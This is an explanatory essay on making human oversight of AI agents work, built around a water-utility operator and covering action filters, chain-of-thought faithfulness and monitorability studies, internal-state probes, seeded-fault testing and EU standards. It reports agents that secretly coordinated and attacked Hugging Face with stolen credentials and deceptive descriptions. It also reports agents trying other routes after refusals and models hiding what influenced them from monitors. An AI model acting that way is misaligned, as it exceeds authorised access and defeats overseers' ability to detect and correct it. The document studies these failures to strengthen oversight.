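Breaks and training can't help when there is more text than anyone could read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

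Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person spending ten seconds on each would need 194 hours to read them. The exchange lasted little more than 120 hours, so even one reader who never slept would have fallen further behind every day. Many messages were also strings of abbreviations that meant little without context.

Besides the messages, METR's investigators had a much larger body of material, about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). A person would take about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to other AI agents.

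METR credits this with making the investigation possible, but also describes problems with the analysis agents. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages, often without pointing out the most important findings, so the investigators had too much analysis to read in addition to the original material.

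The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-sounding description. The summary didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied to protect those copies but could not rule it out.

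### Filtering by other AI systems

If experts who have days need AI to choose what they read, an operator with 90 seconds will too. The utility could have a second AI system check all 600 actions an hour and show her only the suspicious ones.

The detection rates support this. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the human testers refused 143. Only six of the commands the testers refused had got past the check, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943.

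Real mistakes are harder to recognise than planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version in which a quick first stage allowed or flagged each command and a slower second stage reasoned about the flagged ones. Together, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands.

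The first stage alone missed fewer, 6.6%, but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands. The utility would also have to balance missed actions against false alerts. Applied to the agent's 588 routine actions, an 8.5% error rate would give the operator 50 false alerts an hour, and a 0.4% rate would give her about two. Even those two, at 60 seconds each, would raise the share of the twelve announcements she reaches too late from about 17% to 21%. It would be safer to send alerts about routine actions to the duty engineer, who has longer to respond because those actions are easy to undo.

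The filter's inputs matter as much as its error rate. Anthropic's filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the filter to a bad decision, and tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the filter can't distinguish an agent that looked up a job's name before deleting it from one that made the name up.

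That design would be a mistake for the water agent. A filter that received only "open the valve on tank 4" would not have sensor 8's reading of 71%. The utility's filter needs readings straight from the sensors, without the agent's commentary. Anthropic itself advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes.

Nobody sees what the filter passes, so the operator misses the mistakes it fails to recognise and the ordinary traffic that would have taught her what normal looks like. She may also not see an agent look for another route after a refusal, which practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* found agents often do. Claude Code brings in a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the user may first hear of a problem at the agent's third attempt. The utility's district totals should therefore include a count of refused actions.

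The agent and the filter may also share a weakness. If the provider builds both on the same model, they may misread a flooded sensor in the same way, and the operator will take their agreement as confirmation. A filter from a different supplier reduces this risk, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Simple rules, such as comparing two sensors' readings, handle fewer situations but fail for different reasons.

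The utility can also check a sample of what the filter lets through. If the operator checked five randomly chosen routine actions an hour, at 20 seconds each, she would spend less than 3% of her time on them and could do it between announcements. She would see 40 in an eight-hour shift. If one routine action in a hundred had something wrong with it, she would have about a one-in-three chance of being shown at least one example in one shift, and about a 70% chance over three shifts. If a fault affected only one action in 10,000, the sample would probably take months to include an example, and she would still have to recognise it.

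## Whether the display tells the truth

Even with a well-designed entry and enough time to read it, the operator can let a bad release through if the entry is false. If the screen shows "valve closed" while water is pouring into the river, an engineer can check the valve and find the fault. But the engineer has no instrument for checking a false reason, such as "releasing to prevent an overflow" when something else prompted the release.

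### Acts and reasons

The software that carries out the model's requests can record each command, the time and the valve's response without relying on the model, so the record stays accurate even when the model makes mistakes.

The stated reasons for an automated decision usually come from the model itself or from another method that approximates the model's behaviour. The decision results from billions of small calculations, none of which is labelled with the reason. An engineer can test how often a system's stated reasons hold up, but she can't compare any one of them with the true reason.

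A clause can therefore require the record of the system's acts to be accurate. If the record shows eleven releases but the valves opened twelve times, the provider is in breach. For the reasons the system gives, a clause can require only that someone test them and find them reliable at a stated rate, because nobody could verify a promise of "accurate explanations" in a particular case.

A record of acts can accurately log a false sensor reading, so the entry should be "Sensor 7 reads 96%" rather than "The tank is 96% full." The recorder also misses anything that doesn't pass through it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found their own way to exchange messages, which a recorder attached only to their approved tools could have missed. The utility should therefore make the recorder the agent's only route to the outside world.

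Nobody can verify a forecast such as "tank falls to 56%" during the 90 seconds, but the utility can compare it with the tank's actual level afterwards and track how accurate the forecasts are.

### Reasons from feature attribution

Some software, such as a credit-scoring program, calculates a score from a fixed set of inputs. Suppliers often explain such scores with feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed. Two common methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both change the inputs and measure how the output changes, so neither requires anyone to understand the model.

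Suppose the water agent uses a program that scores the need for a release. It gives 60 points if the tank is more than 80% full, plus one point for each millimetre of rain in the forecast, and the agent proposes a release at 50 points or more. Sensor 7 reads 96% and the forecast is for 10 millimetres, so the score is 70. (A real model would have no formula this readable, or nobody would need an attribution method.)

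LIME would produce a reason like this.

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of today's inputs, with tank levels between 91% and 100%, say, and rain between 5 and 15 millimetres.
2. It runs the scoring program on every copy.
3. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to today's inputs.
4. It reports the weights as the reasons.

Every copy has the tank above 80%, so changing the level never changes the score, and the level gets a weight of zero. Each millimetre of rain adds a point. LIME therefore gives the rain forecast as the main reason.

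SHAP would go about it differently.

1. It takes a baseline for comparison, such as an ordinary day with the tank at 60% and 4 millimetres of rain, which scores 4.
2. It replaces the baseline values with today's, one at a time. Changing the level raises the score from 4 to 64, and changing the rain raises it to 70.
3. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the change that each input makes. Here both orders give the same result. With 20 inputs there would be more than two quintillion orders, so the software has to estimate.
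4. It reports the averages, which are 60 points for the level and 6 for the rain. Together they account for the difference between 4 and 70.

SHAP gives the tank level as the main reason. Both calculations are correct, but LIME shows what would change the score if conditions were slightly different, while SHAP shows what makes today different from an ordinary day. Only SHAP's answer would lead the operator to the faulty sensor, but LIME's would too if its copies had included levels below 80%. The reason on her screen could therefore depend on a setting the supplier chose.

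*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had met such conflicts in their daily work. In its online study, 86% of responses showed people either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the conflict. A supplier can therefore choose the method that makes its product look sensible.

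A contract can remove some of that freedom by specifying which question the reason must answer. For the operator, the most useful question is what would have stopped the release. "No release if below 80%" answers it, and an engineer can check that answer by rerunning the program with the level at 79%. The score drops to 10 and there is no release. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment supports this approach.

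### Testing a model's stated reasons

An agent built on a language model may read thousands of words before it acts, and a weight for each word would be of little use to an operator. Its stated reason more often comes from the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Researchers call that text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

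Researchers can't directly observe whether a model's displayed reasoning is truthful, so they plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records the answer and the reasoning.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint towards a wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor favours option C.
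3. If the model switches to the option in the hint, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it. All other cases drop out.
4. A classifier then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning admits the hint ÷ all influenced answers

A utility could do the same by adding a note that the duty manager wants tank four emptied. If the agent then empties a tank it would otherwise have left alone, and the screen gives overflow as the reason, that reason is unfaithful.

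In the best-known early results, from Anthropic in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, according to Young. The models Young tested ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test. The increase doesn't show that the model had become more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the classifier accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model itself may have changed.

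Disclosure also varied with the kind of influence. Models' explanations disclosed the use of an answer key obtained without permission 79.4% of the time, but disclosed reliance on a claim about the model's own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. This is a problem for a control room, where an agent is more likely to follow its own earlier plan than to come across a stolen answer key.

The result also depends on which classifier is used to detect admissions. Across 10,276 influenced answers, one classifier found an admission in 69.7% and another in 82.6%. For the professor hint, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. The more lenient classifier began by searching for phrases such as "professor said", whereas the stricter one checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A supplier could therefore honestly report either 97% or 54% for the same answers.

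A language model can also answer the same question differently when asked twice, so some switches have nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues for this reason that a single run shouldn't count as definitive evidence. Repeating each question several times, with and without the hint, would separate the hint's effect from ordinary variation.

Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models changing their arguments to defend the same answer to logically contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

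*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends a set of tests because no single one detects every kind of failure. The hint test finds reasons that the model makes up to fit an answer it has already reached. In other cases, the model needs to produce the text to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers look for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A model may also evade monitoring, so clean results don't guarantee that the next stated reason is true.

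### Reasoning that a monitor can use

A chain of thought can be faithful and still not help anyone catch a mistake. Monitorability matters more directly to a control room than faithfulness does. Researchers use the term for whether a person or program reading the text can detect the behaviour they are looking for.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how far the two can diverge. They asked a panel of three AI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The panel received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It matched the human verdict on 42% of one model's analyses, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it on 53%. Of 34 incorrect analyses from three models, the panel marked only 4 as incorrect.

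In one of these cases, a model claimed that hidden characters in a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory. The overflow couldn't happen, because the functions in question stop at exactly those characters, but all three judges accepted the claim. They could see all of the model's reasoning, which was technical and fluent but wrong. The water operator would have the same trouble judging a confident paragraph about hydraulics.

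In their other study, a monitor correctly picked out the answers that a hint had changed. But a simple rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. A supplier who advertises a monitor's success should therefore have to show how well the monitor performs without the reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes that comparison for Astra, which the company released in September. A second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra did, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The monitor received only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor detected with the share of innocent cases it correctly passed, so a monitor could not score well by flagging everything.

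Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning was less useful to them than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Astra wrote less, left out evidence the monitor needed, and more often produced an empty or nearly empty chain of thought. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned for longer. Its actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's.

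One set of health questions included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers. Astra's reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the opinion, but its final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's final answers did. A drafter therefore can't assume that a model's private reasoning is always more candid than its final answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving, but the three companies measure such different things that nobody can rank them.

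Model design may leave less reasoning for people to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used "looped Transformers", a design that allows more internal processing before the model writes anything down. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several of the safety experts quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning steps became opaque. Partway through a utility's five-year contract, a routine model update could empty the display field its operators relied on.

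### Summaries in place of the reasoning

Providers may show a summary of a model's chain of thought instead of the full text, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text and partly because it can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A customer looking at a panel headed "Reasoning" may not know which of the two she is reading.

Li and colleagues describe four levels of access: the model's internal calculations, the raw reasoning, a processed version of it, and an explanation written for the user. Moving from one to the next can remove information or add distortions. Suppose the agent's raw reasoning was "Sensor 7 says 96. Sensor 8 says 71, which is odd. Sensor 8 is probably out of date. Release." A summary might read "Tank 4 is nearly full, so water will be released to prevent an overflow." The summary is shorter and clearer, but it omits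 the conflicting reading from Sensor 8, which would have made the operator press STOP.

Li and colleagues did not test summaries, so this concern is reasonable but its size is unmeasured. Young provides some evidence from a related comparison, using a keyword search to detect when models mentioned the hint. They mentioned it in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answer. Short answers leave things out, and a keyword search is a crude way to detect an admission, but the gap appeared in all 12 models.

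Raw text can be unreadable too. In a recent account of misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers would not have followed the original. This is a good model for the utility's log, because the operator can read the short version and an investigator can check it against the original for omissions.

### Reading the model's internal state

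If a model's words are unreliable, one might try to read the calculations behind them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method for this called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every piece of text. The researchers measured how small changes to those numbers alter the words the model is likely to produce, at that point in the text or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand sample texts. Applied to a new text, the lens turns the numbers into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, even if it never does.

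While the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. During safety tests, the lens sometimes produced "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised that it was being tested.

The researchers also changed the numbers to test whether they affected the model's answers. A model asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* answered "Russian". When the researchers used an extended version of the lens to replace the internal pattern for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the answer became "German". This is better evidence than a stated reason, because it shows that the pattern helped to produce the answer.

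The lens takes little compute to run, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest using it to flag transcripts for human review, but they expressly decline to call it sufficient for monitoring. It can name a concept only if it corresponds to a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary, so "blackmail" shows up as fragments. Some of the word lists it produces make no sense. Well-practised behaviour may bypass the patterns it reads. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model has connected them.

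That last limit would be serious at the utility. If the lens produced "sensor", "wrong" and "full", the operator couldn't tell which sensor was wrong or whether the tank was full, and she would have 90 seconds to guess. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents the model over the internet doesn't normally have. In another attempt to look inside a model, Li and colleagues tried seven analyses of why a hint changed its answer and couldn't isolate a compact mechanism with any of them. For now, internal readings aren't ready for an operator's screen, though a provider might use them to send a suspicious run to its own engineers.

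### Whether a doubtful reason is better than none

Given so much uncertainty, a drafter might prefer to leave reasons off the screen. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that models can give coherent but misleading rationales. If the field is blank, the operator can still form her own view, but a fluent but false reason may lead her to abandon a correct judgment, as wrong suggestions led radiologists to do in the mammogram study.

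*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It tested whether models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict how the explaining models would behave. The explanations helped for every model examined, and those from the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The result also held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. An explanation can therefore be incomplete and still be informative, although the predictors in this study were AI models rather than people who had to act under time pressure.

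Which side is right depends on how often the reason misleads the operator when a release is bad. Suppose she catches 50% of bad releases when the screen gives no reason, 70% when it gives a reason that exposes the fault, and 20% when it gives a misleading one. If the reason exposes the fault in 80% of bad releases and misleads in the rest, she catches 60% overall, so it is worth showing. If it exposes the fault in only 40%, she catches 40% and would do better without it. With these invented figures, showing the reason helps only if it exposes the fault in more than 60% of bad releases.

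How often the agent's stated reasons are right has to be measured on bad releases alone, not all releases. If there is one bad release a month among thousands of harmless ones, the reasons could be right 99.9% of the time and still mislead the person watching on every bad one.

The clause should also require reasons that the operator can check, and keep free-form justifications off the live screen. Given the reason "Sensor 7 reads 96% full", she can compare that reading with sensor 8's, which is useful even if she doesn't trust the agent, whereas a vague phrase about network resilience can only reassure her.

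The full reasoning can still serve as input to an alarm. OpenAI monitors its internal use of Astra this way. Its software processes whole runs, including the reasoning, and pages people who can stop the work. An unfaithful passage does less harm there because the software also processes the actions, and the alarm doesn't depend on a person believing the text.

### What to write into the clause

The provisions on actions can be strict. The software that carries out the agent's commands should record them, the agent should be unable to edit the record, and the utility should keep its own copy. If the equipment's sensor reading doesn't match a command, the screen should show both.

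All other items should each carry a label showing their source, since the drafter can set different requirements for each source. The labels can be single words or small symbols that operators learn in training.

| Label | Example | What the clause can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Valve closed; sensor 8 reads 71% | The display matches the instrument, and someone checks the instrument regularly |
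| Recorded | Command to open the valve, 14:32:07 | A complete and exact record |
| Rule | Up to 500 cubic metres without approval | The rule that the software actually applied |
| Calculated | Tank level contributed 60 points | A named method and baseline, and the same result when someone repeats it |
| Agent's account | Releasing to prevent an overflow | A tested rate of reliability |
| Summary | A shortened version of the agent's reasoning | A tested rate, with the original in the log |

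The provider should publish error rates for the agent's account of its reasons and for any summary. A figure from a model's general system card isn't enough. Davies and Bearman recommend five indicators, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each report some of them, but none fully reports all five, and the companies use different tests. Tests based on multiple-choice questions also provide little evidence of how accurately an agent explains its decisions about tank releases.

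The published figure should come from tests on the kind of task the utility uses the system for. It should come with the number of trials, the influences the testers planted, who or what judged the answers, a separate rate for bad actions, and the number of false alarms. The tests should use the same reasoning setting as the live system, because a provider that turned the setting down to save money could get shorter, less informative explanations. The tests should be repeated for each new model version.

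Li and colleagues suggest that anyone making a claim about oversight list each step the claim depends on and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. A buyer would learn more from this list than from a general claim that the system is explainable. For the reason field, the provider might have good evidence that the agent discloses planted influences, no evidence on whether the summary preserves the disclosure, and only an assumption that operators can use it.

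The clause also has to cover a display that stops working. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The US-Canada task force that investigated found that for over an hour nobody in the control room realized the computers weren't working properly. Power lines were failing during that time, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. More recently, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents' attack on Hugging Face if it had been running.

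The water operator couldn't detect a dead feed from silence alone, because with twelve announcements an hour arriving at random, about one ten-minute period in seven contains none. The system should therefore send a numbered signal to the screen every five seconds, by the same route as the announcements, and the screen should return a receipt. If two signals in a row go missing, a separate device that doesn't depend on the feed should sound an alarm. A gap in the numbering would show that an entry had been lost, even if the feed had since recovered.

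The screen's receipt for each announcement can also start the 90 seconds. While the feed is down, the system should hold releases that can wait and telephone the duty engineer about the rest. If the feed works but the agent has given no reason, as may happen more often with models like Astra, the field should read "No reason available". A blank field, or one still showing the previous release's reason, could be mistaken for an ordinary entry.

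## How to test and enforce the requirement

The water utility could sign a contract that names the operator, the eight fields and the 90 seconds, and still not know whether she would stop a bad release. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, separates three things that organisations tend to call a "control". The stated control is what a policy or contract promises, such as human review of everything the AI produces. The operating control is whatever carries out that promise, such as a trained reviewer with enough time and the authority to refuse. Evidence of operation is the record that the promise was carried out.

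At the utility, the clause is the stated control, and the operating control is the screen, the chime, the STOP button and an operator with no other job that shift. The evidence would normally be a log of her acknowledging 96 announcements in eight hours. Because the log would look the same whether she had read every entry or none, it can confirm only that the mechanism ran, not that it worked.

Planting bad releases is a quicker and less damaging way to test whether she catches them than waiting for real ones. The agent makes perhaps one a month, so collecting 29 would take more than two years, and the utility would have to find out afterwards which ones she had missed.

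### A seeded-fault test

Airports already test baggage screeners by planting fake threats. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then displays a message that the image was artificial. The utility could run a similar test in five steps.

1. **Choose the faults.** Someone independent of both the provider and the operator's manager draws up a list from past incidents, near misses and known sensor problems. One entry might name the wrong tank. Another might show both sensors reading 96% although the pumps feeding the tank have been off since breakfast. The list should include some faults that the display wasn't designed to expose.
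2. **Set the pass mark.** The utility and the provider agree on the number of faults, the number of misses allowed and the limit on wrongful stops before anyone sees a result.
3. **Plant the faults during normal work.** Operators know that the utility does this, but not when.
4. **Record what happens.** The log needs to show whether the operator recognised the fault, how long she took to stop it, how many harmless releases she stopped, and how busy she was at the time.
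5. **Repeat the test.** The utility should run it again after six months of use, and whenever the model, the display or the staffing changes. A new operator with a new screen is probably at her most alert.

The third measurement in step 4 matters because an operator who stopped every release would catch every fault. The time to stop should end when the valve's controller confirms the cancellation. An operator who recognises a fault after 95 seconds has detected it but hasn't prevented anything, so the utility should report detection and prevention separately.

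The planted faults also need to be rare, because people in the baggage experiment described earlier missed far more tools when few bags contained one. Planting 29 faults in an afternoon would therefore make the operator seem better at catching them than she is. Planting an average of one per shift would make faults about 1% of the entries she sees. That is still roughly 90 times the real rate of bad releases, so even this test probably overstates how well she would catch a real one.

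A planted fault must not cause a real accident. The false entry should exist only on the screen, with no command behind it and no false reading in the data that the agent or the duty engineer uses. Planted faults would also take up the operator's time. At twelve announcements an hour, about 15% of them would make her more than ten seconds late in reaching a real announcement. While a planted entry is on the screen, the system could hold real releases that can wait, and it could withdraw the planted entry if an urgent release arrives.

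### How many faults to plant

Suppose the utility wants to show with 95% confidence that its operators stop at least 90% of bad releases. They must pass a test that they would pass less than 5% of the time if their true rate were 90% or lower. Stopping 29 planted faults in a row is enough. At a true rate of exactly 90%, the chance of stopping *n* faults in a row is 0.9^n, which is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29.

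One miss raises the required number from 29 to 46. The calculation now has to include every way of missing exactly one:

0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The left side is 5.2% for 45 faults and 4.8% for 46. The same method gives the other figures below.

| Rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 faults | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 faults | 46 | 61 |
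| 95% | 59 faults | 93 | 124 |

The utility has to set the pass mark before it sees the results. If it could start with 29, see a miss and then decide to continue to 46, a team with a true rate of 90% would get two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from under 5% to about 7%.

The shortest test also fails many good operators. A team that stops 95% of bad releases has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 planted faults, and a team that stops 99% would still fail a quarter of the time. If the utility plants 46 faults and allows one miss, the 99% team passes 92% of the time. At one fault per shift and three shifts a day, the 17 extra faults add only about six days, so the longer test is probably worth it.

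These figures apply to the mix of operators and faults tested. If four operators share 29 faults, each sees about seven, and seven catches in a row show only that one person's rate is at least 65%. A good average could hide one weak operator. Similarly, a test with 29 obvious faults would show little about how well operators catch subtle ones.

The utility would almost certainly fail the test as it currently operates. Because announcements overlap, the operator reaches only about 83% of them in time. Even if she instantly recognised every fault she looked at, her chance of stopping 29 in a row would be less than half a percent. The log of how busy she was would show that the queue caused the failure, and that a hold or a second person would help more than a better operator.

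### The Spanish guide

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a version of this test in a non-binding guide to human oversight. The guide came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of the AI Act with real companies. It suggests a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, to see whether the people who will use it rely on it too much. In one example, the AI behind an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose because of abnormal blood values. The doctor should notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one.

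Under the guide, the provider builds the mode and the deployer uses it in training and before the system goes live. AESIA wants the mode limited to test environments because using it in a live system could lead to a real error. This restriction conflicts with planting faults in normal work.

The agency's caution makes sense for the insulin pump, where a test error that nobody catches could lead to an injection. The drawback is that an operator who knows she is in a simulator will look for errors. Before launch, the utility could follow the guide by using a copy of the control room fed with recorded data. It could then plant faults in live work, but only where the false entries can't reach any equipment, and only after asking its regulator whether this is acceptable.

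The guide also doesn't specify how many errors to plant or set a pass mark. Of the 32 items of documentation it suggests keeping, one describes how the forced-error function works, but none records how people performed when it was used. A deployer could therefore complete the file without including any evidence that its overseers catch mistakes.

### European and international standards

The AI Act relies on technical standards, written by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, to fill in details like these. The European Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A provider that follows such a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

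Work on the harmonised standards is late. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" in October 2025 to speed it up. The Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. Following it creates a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so it creates none for the articles on logs, instructions or human oversight.

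Those three subjects belong to a separate standard in three parts, numbered 18229. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Document | Subject | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft of May 2026, sent out for comment |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft published in Germany on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft, as of June 2026 |
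| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft, with comments due by 16 February 2026 |

The third part is the most relevant to a visibility clause. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from DIN, Germany's standards body, includes "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict", "Testing for automation bias" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Article 14 covers none of these as directly. If the final text requires providers to calculate a reaction time and test for overload, it will fill much of the gap the Act leaves. The draft can still change, and reading it costs at least €105.20.

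The logging part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a clause on events that help a deployer monitor the system. This part is written mainly for providers, so the utility's contract would need to give it access to the resulting logs. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* similarly describes the transparency part as requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector.

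ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, are writing the more general logging standard that the European one refers to. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the general standard had reached the final-draft stage. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft, which called for logs during routine operation, during automated monitoring, and when users or operators intervene.

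However, a log that records only the operator's interventions will not show the faults she missed. The utility should also record when each entry appeared and when its 90 seconds ran out, so that the log shows when she did nothing.

DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists the other international document, ISO/IEC 42105, as guidance, so a contract that relied on it would need to turn its recommendations into duties. A clause such as "the provider shall comply with the harmonised standard on human oversight" would currently refer to a standard that doesn't exist. It would be better to write the test into the contract and provide for a review when the standard appears. Outsiders may also find it hard to follow how the standards are changing. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how they are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance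 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Whether people can do what the rules ask

A seeded-fault test might show that nobody can do the overseer's job. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this is usually the case. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The documents include Canadian rules under which a person makes the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition.

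Green finds two flaws in human oversight policies. Most research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies describe. The policies therefore make it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person is supposedly there to catch errors. An agency can buy a poor system, add a reviewer, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. On this view, a human oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because it ends debate about whether the government should use the system at all.

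The remedy has two stages. First, the agency must justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If it can't produce that evidence, it shouldn't use the algorithm for those decisions. Second, the agency publishes the justification and waits for public review and approval.

Much of Green's argument concerns judges, social workers and other officials who receive a prediction about a person and then decide what to do. The water operator may do better because her task is narrower and she can check a physical fact. The remedy still suits her case, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on her. A private utility has no voters to consult, but it could send its test results to a regulator and publish a summary. Evidence from before launch can't show how months of routine will affect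 her attention, so approval should lapse unless a later test supports renewing it.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine called on legislators to require randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the approval process for high-risk AI. It argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if oversight couldn't prevent its biases.

The article cites an experiment by its author and colleagues in which people worked with an algorithm over several rounds. They didn't learn to disregard its poor recommendations, even when told how it worked. The article gives no figures for the size of the effect. It also says that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when British child welfare experts corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

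Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, makes very similar proposals and adds that people should receive feedback on their past decisions so they can learn from them. A seeded-fault test can provide this feedback by revealing each planted fault on the screen once the 90 seconds are over. The feedback will probably keep operators more alert, so a good result would hold only while the utility keeps planting faults.

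At the utility, a randomised trial could test whether seeing the agent's stated reason helps operators detect faults. The system would show the reason on randomly chosen shifts and hide it on the rest. If the reason raised the detection rate from 50% to 70%, the utility would need about 93 planted faults under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one fault per shift, the trial would take two months. A provider could run such a trial before selling the system, but it couldn't reproduce every customer's control room, and a display that passed with an attentive tester might fail with an operator who has three other screens to watch.

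*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) relies on harmonised standards instead of compulsory trials. Under its proposal, the standards would refer to the state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, and both providers and deployers would be responsible for following that research. This would be easier to adopt than a trial for every product. But research on radiologists or drivers can't establish how well a particular utility's operators read their own screen, so it doesn't replace a local test.

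Legislators keep requiring human oversight despite the discouraging evidence. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), suggests that oversight also serves organisations in ways that have little to do with catching errors. The law may treat the human as a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input to a supply chain. Each arrangement gives the organisation a different way to manage efficiency, legal compliance and liability.

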